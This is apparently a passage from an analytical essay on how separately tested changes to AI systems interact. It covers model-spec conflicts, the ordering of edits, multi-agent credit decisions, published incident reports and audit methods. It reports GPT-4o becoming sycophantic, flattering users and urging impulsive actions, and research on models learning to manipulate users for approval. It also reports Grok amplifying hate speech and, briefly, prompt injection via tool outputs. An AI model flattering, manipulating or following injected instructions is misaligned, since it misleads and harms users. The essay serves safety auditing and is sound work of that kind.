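Much of a harness is written in ordinary language, and so are the specifications that some developers use to train their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, includes the principle "assume best intentions" and also restricts what its models may help with. An auditor can understand each of these principles, just as a telephone customer could understand call waiting.

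In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a different Zhang, with Sleight and colleagues (2025), looked for requests on which such principles conflict. They started with 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in conversations with the model Claude, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that no answer could satisfy without favouring one value over the other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

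The researchers added slanted versions of each request and removed unusable ones, leaving more than 410,000 requests. Twelve models from four companies answered them, and the researchers used a language model to score each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, at least two models differed significantly on over 220,000, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

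Disagreement alone doesn't show that any principles conflict, because different companies may want different answers. The researchers therefore took five OpenAI models, all covered by the same specification, and had three models judge whether their answers complied with it. The judges were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was also one of the five and so judged its own answers too. A majority of the judges decided. Each row of the table covers 1,000 requests:

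| Requests | All five models comply | At least one does not | None complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues interpret the last column as a sign of faults in the specification. If five different answers all break it, perhaps no answer could comply. Some of the requests they examined fit this explanation. For example, when a user asks for information that might be dangerous but might also serve legitimate research, a model breaks a safety principle if it answers and "assume best intentions" if it refuses.

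The numbers are weaker evidence than these examples because difficult requests cause more failures of every kind, including failures by all five models at once. When at least one model failed on a request, all five failed 4.6% of the time in the random sample and 6.2% of the time in the sample with high disagreement among the OpenAI models. Most of the increase in the last column could therefore come from harder requests rather than from contradictions in the text.

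The judges also disagreed with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement, a majority of judges found that all five models had failed. If one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure, the figure was 49.4%.

Some of the judges' disagreements came from the wording of the specification. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Of two judges who had the complete specification, one accepted the resulting curriculum because it contained nothing false, and the other rejected it because leaving out well-established theories was itself inaccurate.

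The study's best evidence is the individual requests, which anyone can compare with OpenAI's specification. They show that understanding each principle may not be enough to predict what a model should do when two apply. The study doesn't show how many of the principles conflict, because it began with pairs of values rather than pairs of clauses. It also used deliberately difficult requests, so its counts don't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary conversations.

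### Several changes to one model

Changes can also interact inside the language model, where there is no text for an auditor to read. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) studied three kinds of change that developers make after training. Editing replaces a fact the model has learned. Unlearning removes knowledge, for example about biological weapons. Compression reduces the computing resources a model needs by deleting some of its numbers or storing them less precisely.

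They tried 417 combinations, mostly on the model Llama-3 8B, and applied each pair of changes in both orders. Their measure of order sensitivity is the difference between the two results:

|score(edit, then compress) − score(compress, then edit)|

A score of 1 means that the model gives the new answer to every edited question. When they edited the model by fine-tuning, which is a short period of extra training, it scored 0.99 before compression. They then combined this with two methods of compression, GPTQ and AWQ, both of which stored each number in 4 bits instead of 16:

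| Compression method | Edit, then compress | Compress, then edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| AWQ | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Editing the model before compressing it is clearly better with GPTQ and slightly worse with AWQ, so a developer who switched from one to the other would need to change the order too. A general test of the model might not reveal the problem. The two GPTQ versions scored 0.59 and 0.58 on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, although one had lost far more of its edits than the other.

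The order in which procedures are applied to a model can also affect its safety. The original model correctly answered 58% of a set of questions about hazardous biology and computer security, where guessing would give 25%. After unlearning with a method called RMU and then compression with GPTQ, it correctly answered 27%. Kolbeinsson and colleagues report a difference of 18 percentage points between the two orders, so the model scored about 45% when it was compressed first. A checklist that recorded only the names of the procedures would be identical for both versions.

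Many combinations caused little trouble. For example, RMU and editing hardly affected each other in either order. Some of the larger effects may also be specific to one model. The editing method MEMIT and Wanda, a method that deletes some of a model's weights, showed an order sensitivity of 0.24 on Llama-3, but 0.00 and 0.01 on two other models. On Llama-3, deleting 35% of the weights after editing also preserved more edits than deleting 25%. This is hard to explain and suggests that the 0.24 may be a quirk of one setting.

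The researchers also applied MEMIT, Wanda and RMU together in all six possible orders. Based on the results, they recommend compressing first, unlearning second and editing last. On the version of Llama-3 trained to follow instructions, this order preserved 86.7% of the edits, and the model answered 31.5% of the hazardous questions. Editing first, compressing second and unlearning last did better on both measures, preserving 94.6% of the edits with 27.0% of the hazardous questions answered. The recommended order scored higher on general knowledge, so the choice depends on which of the three changes matters most to the developer.

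Order may matter even earlier, during training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on the same four datasets, but put the safety data in a different position each time. They then applied identical unlearning to every copy. The experiment bears on whether auditors can predict how a model will respond to a later change from a list of its training data alone, or also need to know the order.

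### The order in which agents speak

Developers can also chain whole agents together, as AT&T's engineers chained feature boxes. In *Position*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had copies of one language model act as regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate in deciding on invented credit applications. Each agent read what the earlier ones had written, and the last one made the decision. The researchers tried all 24 orders of the four roles, keeping the instructions and applications the same.

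With a small model, the share of applications approved ranged from 67% to over 95%, depending on the order in which the agents spoke. Approval was lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives the range for large models as 14 percentage points in one sentence and more than 21 in another. Changing the order also changes which agent makes the final decision, so the experiment doesn't separate the influence of speaking first from that of deciding last.

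Bajaj and colleagues then had the four agents judge each application independently and passed their opinions to another copy of the model for a decision. This removed the effect of order, since no agent saw what another had written. But the small model now approved about 98% of all applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit. Approval rates for different demographic groups became almost equal because nearly everyone was approved. An auditor who compared only those rates would have concluded that the system was fair and missed that it had almost stopped assessing credit risk.

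## Incident reports from deployed AI systems

Researchers chose the combinations in all of these experiments. Since 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have also published accounts of failures in products that people were using, and in several of these accounts the company attributes the failure to more than one change. The changes may have interacted, but it is also possible that one faulty change caused the failure alone, or that several separate faults reached users in the same month.

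### Telling an interaction from a defect

Suppose a developer makes two changes, A and B, to a system that works, and the system then fails. The developer can take each change out of the failing system in turn:

| Without A | Without B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Interaction: the failure needs both changes |
| Works | Fails | A is faulty by itself |
| Fails | Works | B is faulty by itself |
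| Fails | Fails | Each is faulty by itself, or the cause is something else |

When an update contains two changes, A and B, removing each in turn gives the same information as the four-way comparison by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, because removing one leaves only the other in place. A developer who removes A, sees the system recover and stops there knows that the failure depended on A, but not whether it also depended on B. Removing both at once shows only that the cause was somewhere in the update.

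The developer also has to measure whatever went wrong. Otherwise a change that causes the failure by itself will look acceptable.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users when it should have corrected or resisted them. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day.

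OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term user feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated explanation. Developers test many small adjustments separately, combine them in one model and evaluate the result. The April update included changes to the use of user feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes had each "looked beneficial individually" but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined.

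The suggested mechanism involves reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes gives the flattering answer an extra 0.15. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.05, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.10, so training favours it. The failure appears only when both changes are present, even though their effects simply add up.

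OpenAI tested the combined model before release for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and safety, though the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Staff also tried the model by hand, and a small group of users compared it with the existing one. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, in Khaleej Times, cites four employees who said users preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily.

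Accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

The lack of a sycophancy test weakens OpenAI's explanation. Without one, any of the changes could have increased sycophancy by itself and still looked beneficial individually. The ratings are an obvious possible cause. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes simulations in which models trained to win users' approval learned to manipulate them, even without a new memory feature or fresher data.

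*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined several possible sources of sycophancy separately. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In a separate experiment on 14 models, putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. So user preferences and stored personal information could each have pushed GPT-4o toward sycophancy. But the study did not examine the April update or measure the sources' combined effect.

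OpenAI reports no experiment in which it retrained the model with one of the changes left out. Rolling back the update removed all the changes at once, and according to The Decoder, the old version also had sycophancy problems. An interaction is plausible, but OpenAI inferred it and has not shown that the problem required more than one change.

### A workaround that hid another fault

Anthropic had better evidence for a fault that degraded some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces it to the code that chooses each token, a word or part of a word, on Google's TPU chips:

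1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that this code occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero. They added a workaround.
2. They later found a cause. Some steps calculated with 16-bit numbers and others with 32-bit numbers, so the steps could disagree about which token was most probable.
3. On 26 August 2025, they deployed new code that corrected the mismatch. They removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.
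4. Another operation, "approximate top-k", quickly finds the most probable tokens. It sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The workaround had been hiding this bug, which now affected users.

By the removal test, this looks like an interaction. Nobody had noticed a problem with the approximate operation while the workaround was in place, and the new code would presumably have worked with an exact operation, which Anthropic later adopted. But the approximate operation was also faulty by itself, because it sometimes lost the most probable token when it was supposed to be inaccurate only about the least probable ones.

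The removal test therefore needs a second check of whether each part meets its own specification. Call waiting and call forwarding both do, so their clash is a true interaction. Approximate top-k did not meet its specification, so that incident came from an ordinary defect that another part had hidden. The distinction affects the remedy, because engineers can fix a defect without deciding which of two legitimate features should give way. It matters less when planning a change, because removing apparently redundant code can cause a failure in either case.

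Anthropic had firm evidence that the bug existed, because a short program reproduced the wrong results on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. The evidence about which models it affected was mixed. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5, inferred it in Opus 3 from users' complaints, and could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Two other faults were present at the same time. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, about 20 times the original rate. Without the routing error, the traffic change would presumably have been harmless. The other fault was a configuration error, deployed on 25 August, that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters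 into English answers. Anthropic fixed it by reversing a single change.

These overlapping faults were hard to diagnose because they produced different symptoms on different platforms. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too, while other users saw nothing unusual. The top-k bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. An engineer who removed suspect code could have seen the bug disappear for an unrelated reason.

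Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems.

### Instructions that combine badly

A system prompt seems easier to diagnose because an engineer can delete one line and run the model again. xAI did this after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X on 8 July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update had added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. The instructions were active for 16 hours.

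xAI conducted "multiple ablations", experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, and identified three lines as responsible. They told Grok not to fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. Each might produce a tolerable answer in a friendly discussion. In a thread that already contained hate speech, they led Grok to reinforce it.

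This could be an interaction among the three lines, but xAI did not publish the results of removing each one. It attributes part of the problem to the line about tone, which caused Grok to give priority to earlier posts in a thread, however unpleasant. That line may have been harmful by itself. The software that added outdated instructions was defective whether or not the instructions interacted.

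Other instructions may also have contributed. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI's statement, copied on the site *groks instructies*, does not mention this change, so it leaves open whether the old lines would have had the same effect without the new instruction. An auditor who read only the public instructions would have missed the old lines that the update had added.

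xAI later described a more obvious interaction in a newer model, Grok 4, in a statement quoted by the programmer Willison on his weblog. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet because it had none. It found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", a name from the July incident, and this led to undesirable answers. Having no surname is harmless, and so is searching for an unknown fact, but together they made the answer depend on what strangers had posted.

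A case from 2026 is better documented. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints about its programming agent, Claude Code, to three changes. One was a line added to the system prompt on 16 April to shorten answers. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. According to Anthropic, the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

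Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider range of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the new line on 20 April. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models showed the drop, but Anthropic does not say how many tasks the test contained or how much the scores normally vary.

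The experiment is good evidence that the line contributed to the decline, but weaker evidence of an interaction. To show that the line was harmful only in combination with the other changes, Anthropic would also have had to add it alone to the old prompt and find no drop on the same test. The report includes no such result. A short length limit on explanations could plausibly make a programming agent worse under either prompt.

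The other two changes were separate problems. On 4 March, Anthropic deliberately reduced the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster, then reversed the decision when users objected. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that affected users who returned after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear its old reasoning once when they returned, but it kept doing so at every turn. Claude continued to work with less and less record of why it had taken earlier steps.

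An unrelated internal experiment with message queues made this bug harder to reproduce, and another unrelated change, to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later tested whether its models could have caught the bug by reviewing the code. Opus 4.7 found it when given the related code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not.

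### What companies publish

The companies responsible for these failures decided what to publish about them, as telephone companies had done. Many faults get much less explanation than these did. For example, OpenAI's status page entry *Codex Github Issues* (2026) records increased errors on 22 January 2026 and a recovery 34 minutes later, but gives no cause. A company also has some incentive to blame a combination of causes, because then no single decision looks obviously wrong. But OpenAI did admit that releasing the April update was a mistake.

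Nobody can calculate from these reports how often changes interact, because companies do not publish how many changes they combine without trouble. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but does not say how many adjustments each contained. The reports also over-represent failures that users notice. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT had become too flattering, but a small decline in the accuracy of rarely requested advice might never prompt an investigation.

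Outsiders can rarely repeat the diagnosis in an incident report. They cannot retrain GPT-4o without the thumbs-up signal, or run Anthropic's old token-selection code on the company's servers. They have a better chance when the faulty part is public, as with the command-line program for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found a combination of changing behaviour and smaller faults rather than a single large cause. For example, Codex became less accurate when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, and some older hardware performed slightly worse. The team also removed more than 60 switches for optional behaviour to reduce the number of possible causes. The report describes an accumulation of problems and gives no evidence that any of them caused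 harm only in combination with another.

In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside programmer johnzfitch claims to have found a cause that the investigation missed. According to johnzfitch, a security measure that ran each time the program started had been slowing Codex down since a release on 1 October. The programmer reported the problem on 8 January 2026, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce it, and lists a fix dated the next day.

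## How far the telephone experience transfers to auditing AI

An incident report explains a failure that has already happened, but an auditor has to judge a system before it fails. The telephone record supports an argument about what such an audit must include:

1. Telephone engineers specified and understood features individually.
2. Combinations of those features still failed.
3. Developers also assemble AI systems from parts that they examine separately.
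4. An audit that examines only the parts is therefore not enough to show that an AI system is safe.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is only partly true. Customers could understand call waiting in a few sentences, and the contestants of 1998 had a complete diagram of every feature. But the code in working switches was old and badly documented, and even the winning team misread some of the short English descriptions. Engineers' poor understanding of the separate features may explain some of the recorded cases in which features failed together. It doesn't explain the conflict between call screening and call forwarding, whose guarantees contradict each other when Ana calls Ben's busy line, however well anybody understands them.

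The second premise is certain if it means only that such failures happened, though the recorded cases don't show how often.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and many of the companies selling these agents did not train the underlying model. For example, HubSpot's Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models, HubSpot supplies the platform, and its business customers fill in the prompts. Neither HubSpot nor the customer can see everything the other contributes. This arrangement resembles the Intelligent Network, which also had many suppliers. An agent that OpenAI or Anthropic builds on its own model is closer to AT&T's CallVantage, because one company can test most of the parts together.

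The conclusion can be reached without the telephone precedent. Suppose one agent reads a company's payroll, another reads the lunch menu, a third prints documents in the payroll office, and a fourth publishes documents on the web. The payroll reader is safe with the printer, and the menu reader is safe with the publisher. An auditor who approves agents one at a time must approve all four to allow both pairs. But those approvals also allow the payroll reader to work with the publisher, which could put everyone's salary on the web. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses the same reasoning in a proof.

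The auditor could instead refuse to approve the payroll reader, because some other agent might make it dangerous. Auditing each component separately can therefore be safe if the auditor is strict enough, but it will then rule out combinations that people need.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) contains a similar proof and an efficient method for computing which capabilities an agent can safely gain. The method needs a description of what capabilities make possible in combination. If nobody has recorded that an agent able to both read the payroll and publish on the web can reveal salaries, the method will classify the pair as safe.

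Competent telephone engineers kept missing feature interaction failures, even though they had a commercial interest in avoiding them. A proof could not have shown this, or which remedies they tried.

### Parts without specifications

Kästner, Kang and Apel argue in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) that people who combine machine-learning models can learn from feature interaction research. The main difficulty with the comparison, as they also point out, is that learned components lack specifications.

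They contrast the photograph-captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied with a program that prepares tax returns. The tax program might have separate parts that calculate adjusted income, calculate deductions and write the return. Each part's output is right or wrong for the input it received, so an engineer can trace a wrong return to the part responsible. Correcting that part never makes the program less correct, though it may expose an error elsewhere that the first error had hidden.

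No one can check a caption this way. Developers train a model to describe photographs because nobody can write the rules for a good description, and the people who judge the results sometimes disagree. Developers measure how often the model does well and accept some mistakes.

Such measurements don't determine how often the whole system is right. Suppose a system is right only when both of its models are right, and each model is right for 95% of inputs. The system is right for 95% of inputs if the models always fail on the same ones, and for 90% if they never do. Even this range assumes that the second model does as well on the first model's output as on its own test data. That may be false, since a later part can come to rely on an earlier part's usual mistakes.

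The missing specifications also affect the definition of a feature interaction. The usual test is whether B + F1 + F2 still satisfies the specifications p1 and p2. Without them, an auditor can observe that two models behave differently together than they do separately, but has no agreed standard for calling the difference a failure.

Kästner and colleagues answer that ordinary software has the same problem to a lesser degree. Most specifications are informal and incomplete, and engineers manage anyway. In one of their examples, an add-on for the blogging program WordPress replaces the code "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another replaces ":]" with a smiley. If the smiley add-on runs first, it replaces the ":]" at the end of the weather code, and readers see "[:weather" followed by a smiley.

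A better specification of the weather add-on would not have helped much. A specification that required text no other add-on had changed would have prevented anyone from combining the weather add-on with add-ons that change text, while one that allowed any change could not have guaranteed anything.

This makes the comparison persuasive up to a point. Anyone who sees the garbled forecast can tell it is wrong and write a rule about which add-on goes first. But an auditor who finds that a new memory makes an agent slightly more agreeable may never have such a clear rule. The telephone methods transfer best to requirements that people can state exactly, such as "never send money without approval".

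### What makes AI systems harder to audit

A telephone switch given the same events at the same times should do the same thing, but a language model may not, so a single run proves little. Researchers don't always allow for this. *The Regression Tax* (2026) compares agents with and without skills, which are reusable written guidance, in 5,832 runs. A critical review, *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), points out that the study ran each task only once under each condition and did not estimate the variation between runs.

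AI agents also communicate differently from telephone equipment, which exchanged a small set of signals. Engineers could list everything that a flash might mean. Agents often exchange sentences, and the wording can matter as much as the facts. In the credit experiment by Bajaj and colleagues, agents acting as risk managers took phrases such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" as a sign of hidden risk, which raised refusals by 23% compared with neutral descriptions of the same data. A sentence can also act as a command. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks in which an agent follows instructions hidden in text that a tool returns.

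Some parts of an AI system can't be removed once the model is trained. An engineer can delete a line from a prompt, but to find out what a reward signal did, they would have to train the model again without it. This is presumably why OpenAI could only suggest that several changes had combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic.

Stopping the system is also often less effective with AI agents. Many telephone methods ended the call when they found a clash, which did little harm. An agent may already have paid a bill or emailed a colleague by the time a monitor notices a problem. Jing and colleagues add that undoing a failure becomes much harder when agents share a memory. Other agents may have acted on a bad entry before anyone found it.

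These differences make it harder to predict how a combination will behave from its parts, which strengthens the case against relying on component-level audits. They also mean an auditor can't use the telephone remedies unchanged.

### Cheap reruns and combinations that work

AI developers have an advantage over telephone companies in that they can run an agent on the same tasks hundreds of times, with and without each part. A telephone company could not replay a day's traffic on a national network with one feature switched off.

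*Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) includes such a comparison. The agent had two channels for feeding the results of earlier tasks back into what it had stored, one for facts and one for skills. The researchers tried every combination:

| Feedback to facts | Feedback to skills | Successes out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 379 |
| On | Off | 362 |
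| Off | On | 343 |
| Off | Off | 358 |

Feedback to skills added 17 successes when feedback to facts was on but reduced successes by 15 when feedback to facts was off, a difference of 32 successes, or 5.3 percentage points. The agent did best with both kinds of feedback, but a developer who tried feedback to skills alone would have rejected it.

But even 600 results for each combination may be too few. If the results were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about four percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Reducing the error to one point would take about 9,600 results per combination. Reruns take less effort than telephone trials, but an auditor still needs a great many to measure small interactions.

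Another reply is that most combinations work. Kästner and colleagues say this themselves about add-ons for WordPress and the Chrome browser. The harness experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this, since more than 98% of the eligible pairs passed in their broadest collection of tasks.

The effects of combining some components may even be predictable. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) calculated how likely each agent would have been to take each action in a set of recorded task runs. These likelihoods determine each agent's position on a map, and adding a component to an agent's harness changes that position. Adding several components moved an agent by approximately the sum of their separate movements, although the accuracy of this approximation varied with the component and the environment.

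An auditor might use such a map to look first at the pairs for which the sum predicts badly. Checking only those pairs would be risky, because two effects that add up can still cross a limit that neither reaches alone, as in the invented example of the reward signals. A map based on typical actions may also miss something an agent does once in a thousand runs.

Component-level audits are useful but insufficient. They would have caught many of the problems in the banking tests by Zhang and colleagues, so Bajaj and colleagues go too far when they write that evaluating individual models "target[s] the wrong object". In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) also argue that individually well-behaved models can fail together, but they only classify the risks and leave the experiments for later.

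### Rules for the whole system

Kästner and colleagues suggest testing invariants, which are statements that should stay true whatever else is installed. The weather add-on could come with a test that a forecast appears in the right place. Running that test with the other add-ons switched on would expose the clash with the smiling face. For an agent, the invariant might be that no payment goes out without approval, and the auditor would check this in every run.

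Someone has to identify the invariants first. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, including Kang and Kästner, 2026) proposes a method for this. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a form of hazard analysis used in aviation and other high-risk fields to find dangerous interactions rather than broken parts.

Their example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a calendar. It has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. Suppose Ana books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when she already has a meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting and emails Bob to explain why. Each tool has worked correctly, and Bob now knows about Ana's treatment. The analysis would go like this:

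1. List the people whom the agent affects, including Ana and the others at her meetings.
2. Write down what each of them values, and turn it into a possible loss. Ana could lose her privacy, and Bob could miss a change of time.
3. Look for behaviour that would cause the loss, such as putting details of one event into an email about another.
4. Turn the losses worth preventing into requirements.
5. Turn the requirements into exact rules about data and tool calls, which a program outside the agent can enforce.

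Two of the resulting rules are that an email must not contain information that is private from its recipient, and that the agent must email every attendee directly after changing an event. The program would block some actions, require others, allow harmless ones, and ask the user about the rest. It needs labels that identify private data and describe what each tool can do.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a model of the system written in Alloy, a language whose analyser checks every possible run up to a chosen length. The analyser quickly found ways to leak private data when the model had no rules, but found none after the rules were added. The agent could still move meetings and notify people under the rules. These results are preliminary and come only from a model. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules, and a wrong label could defeat it.

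Safety rules can also interact with each other. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that forbids the agent to send any email after it has listed Ana's events. But the agent has to list the events to find a conflict, and another rule requires it to email the attendees after moving a meeting, so it can't obey both. An auditor needs to check the safety rules in combination too.

Writing the rules is also a large part of the work. In the tests in *ToolGuardian* (2026), on a system that enforces similar rules, applying the rules took negligible computing compared with steps such as evaluation by a language model. The effort of writing the rules and their exceptions mattered more. The tests also suggest that single tool calls are relatively easy to check, and that a series of calls that each look reasonable is harder.

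Rules of this kind cover only the hazards that somebody thought of. For unknown hazards, Kästner and colleagues prefer to prepare in advance through the system's design. Isolation limits how the parts can affect one another. Android, for example, keeps apps out of each other's files. A default resolution settles conflicts that nobody foresaw. If a self-driving car's cruise control, map and emergency brake call for different speeds, for instance, the car can take the lowest.

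They also cite Android, which asks the user to choose when several apps can handle a request. A prompt of this kind appeared on Thüm's phone when nobody was there to answer it, so an auditor should ask what happens under any default if the user is away.

### An audit of an agent with 20 optional parts

Suppose an agent has 20 parts that its owner can switch on or off, such as a memory, a payment tool and a step that asks for approval. The parts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and can be set in more than a million configurations. Yet eight configurations are enough to test every pair with both parts on, both off, and each on without the other.

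To build them, the auditor switches every part on in configuration 1. Each part is also on in three of the other seven configurations, and no two parts have the same three. There are 35 ways to choose three from seven, which is more than enough for 20 parts. The table gives three of them:

| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | on | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |
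| Approval step | on | on | on | off | on | off | off | off |
| Payment tool | on | on | on | off | off | on | off | off |

Any two parts are both on in configuration 1. Each is also on in three other configurations, and no two parts have the same three, so each part is on somewhere without the other. At most seven configurations have either part on, which leaves at least one with both off.

Testers call such a set a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate them, including ACTS and PICT. Generating one is harder when some parts depend on one another or can't run together. According to *SeqTG* (2026), finding the smallest set is then NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. In its trials, two widely used programs used about 40% of their tests to cover the last 10%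 of the pairs.

The eight configurations don't cover every combination of settings for every group of three parts. In the table, the memory and the payment tool are never on together while the approval step is off. If the agent misuses a remembered account number only when nobody has to approve the payment, this audit will miss it. The auditor could add 20 configurations that each switch off only one part, as Abal and colleagues proposed for Linux. One of these would switch off the approval step, and the total would still be only 28.

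What testing all pairs covers also depends on what the auditor counts as a part. *M³-Test* (2026) gives an example in which testers alter both a picture and a question about it. If they count each altered picture and each altered question as a single option, testing all pairs means trying every picture with every question. If they describe each alteration by its kind and strength, they can cover all pairs of these values with fewer tests, but some pictures and questions are never tested together. A claim to have covered every pair therefore means little without a list of what the testers paired.

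Even a perfect covering array ensures only that the parts are switched on together. The calendar agent could have all its tools on for months without leaking anything, because a leak requires a private appointment that conflicts with a meeting. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that tests of a whole harness reveal only the interactions that the test tasks trigger. The auditor therefore has to supply situations that trigger the interactions, and hazard analysis is one way to find them.

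Even in a situation that can trigger the failure, the agent may behave well most of the time. If it fails in 1% of such runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. The auditor therefore needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The failure may depend on a particular setting of two parts that occurs in only one of the eight configurations, so each configuration needs 299 runs, or 2,392 in total. At a minute each, these would take one machine about 40 hours. Testing a hundred situations would take 239,200 runs. If the failure occurred only once in 10,000 runs, each configuration would need about 30,000 runs.

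These calculations assume the runs are independent. Repeating almost the same request 299 times doesn't reveal how the agent handles other requests. When a run fails, about half the parts may be on, so the auditor has to remove parts one at a time and repeat the runs to find the cause.

Later changes require more testing. If the owner adds a part, the auditor can assign it a combination of three configurations that no other part has. The new part will be off in four of the eight configurations, so their old results remain valid, but the other four need another 1,196 runs in total. If the developer replaces the language model, all eight need new runs.

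Skipping this step would be unwise. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) changed the tools, skills and helper agents available to agents, and found that the agents did not reliably keep their earlier abilities. An average score can hide such losses if an agent gains more tasks than it loses, so the auditor should compare results task by task. Repeating whole-system tests also takes many runs. In the banking experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the published method SHE used 1,200 extra runs for each update and still did not prevent every failure.

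### What developers test now

Few developers publish evidence of testing a complete agent. Staufer and colleagues found that only four of the 30 agents they studied had their own system card, which covers the product as well as the model behind it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23.

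These counts reflect only what companies publish, and some probably test more. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

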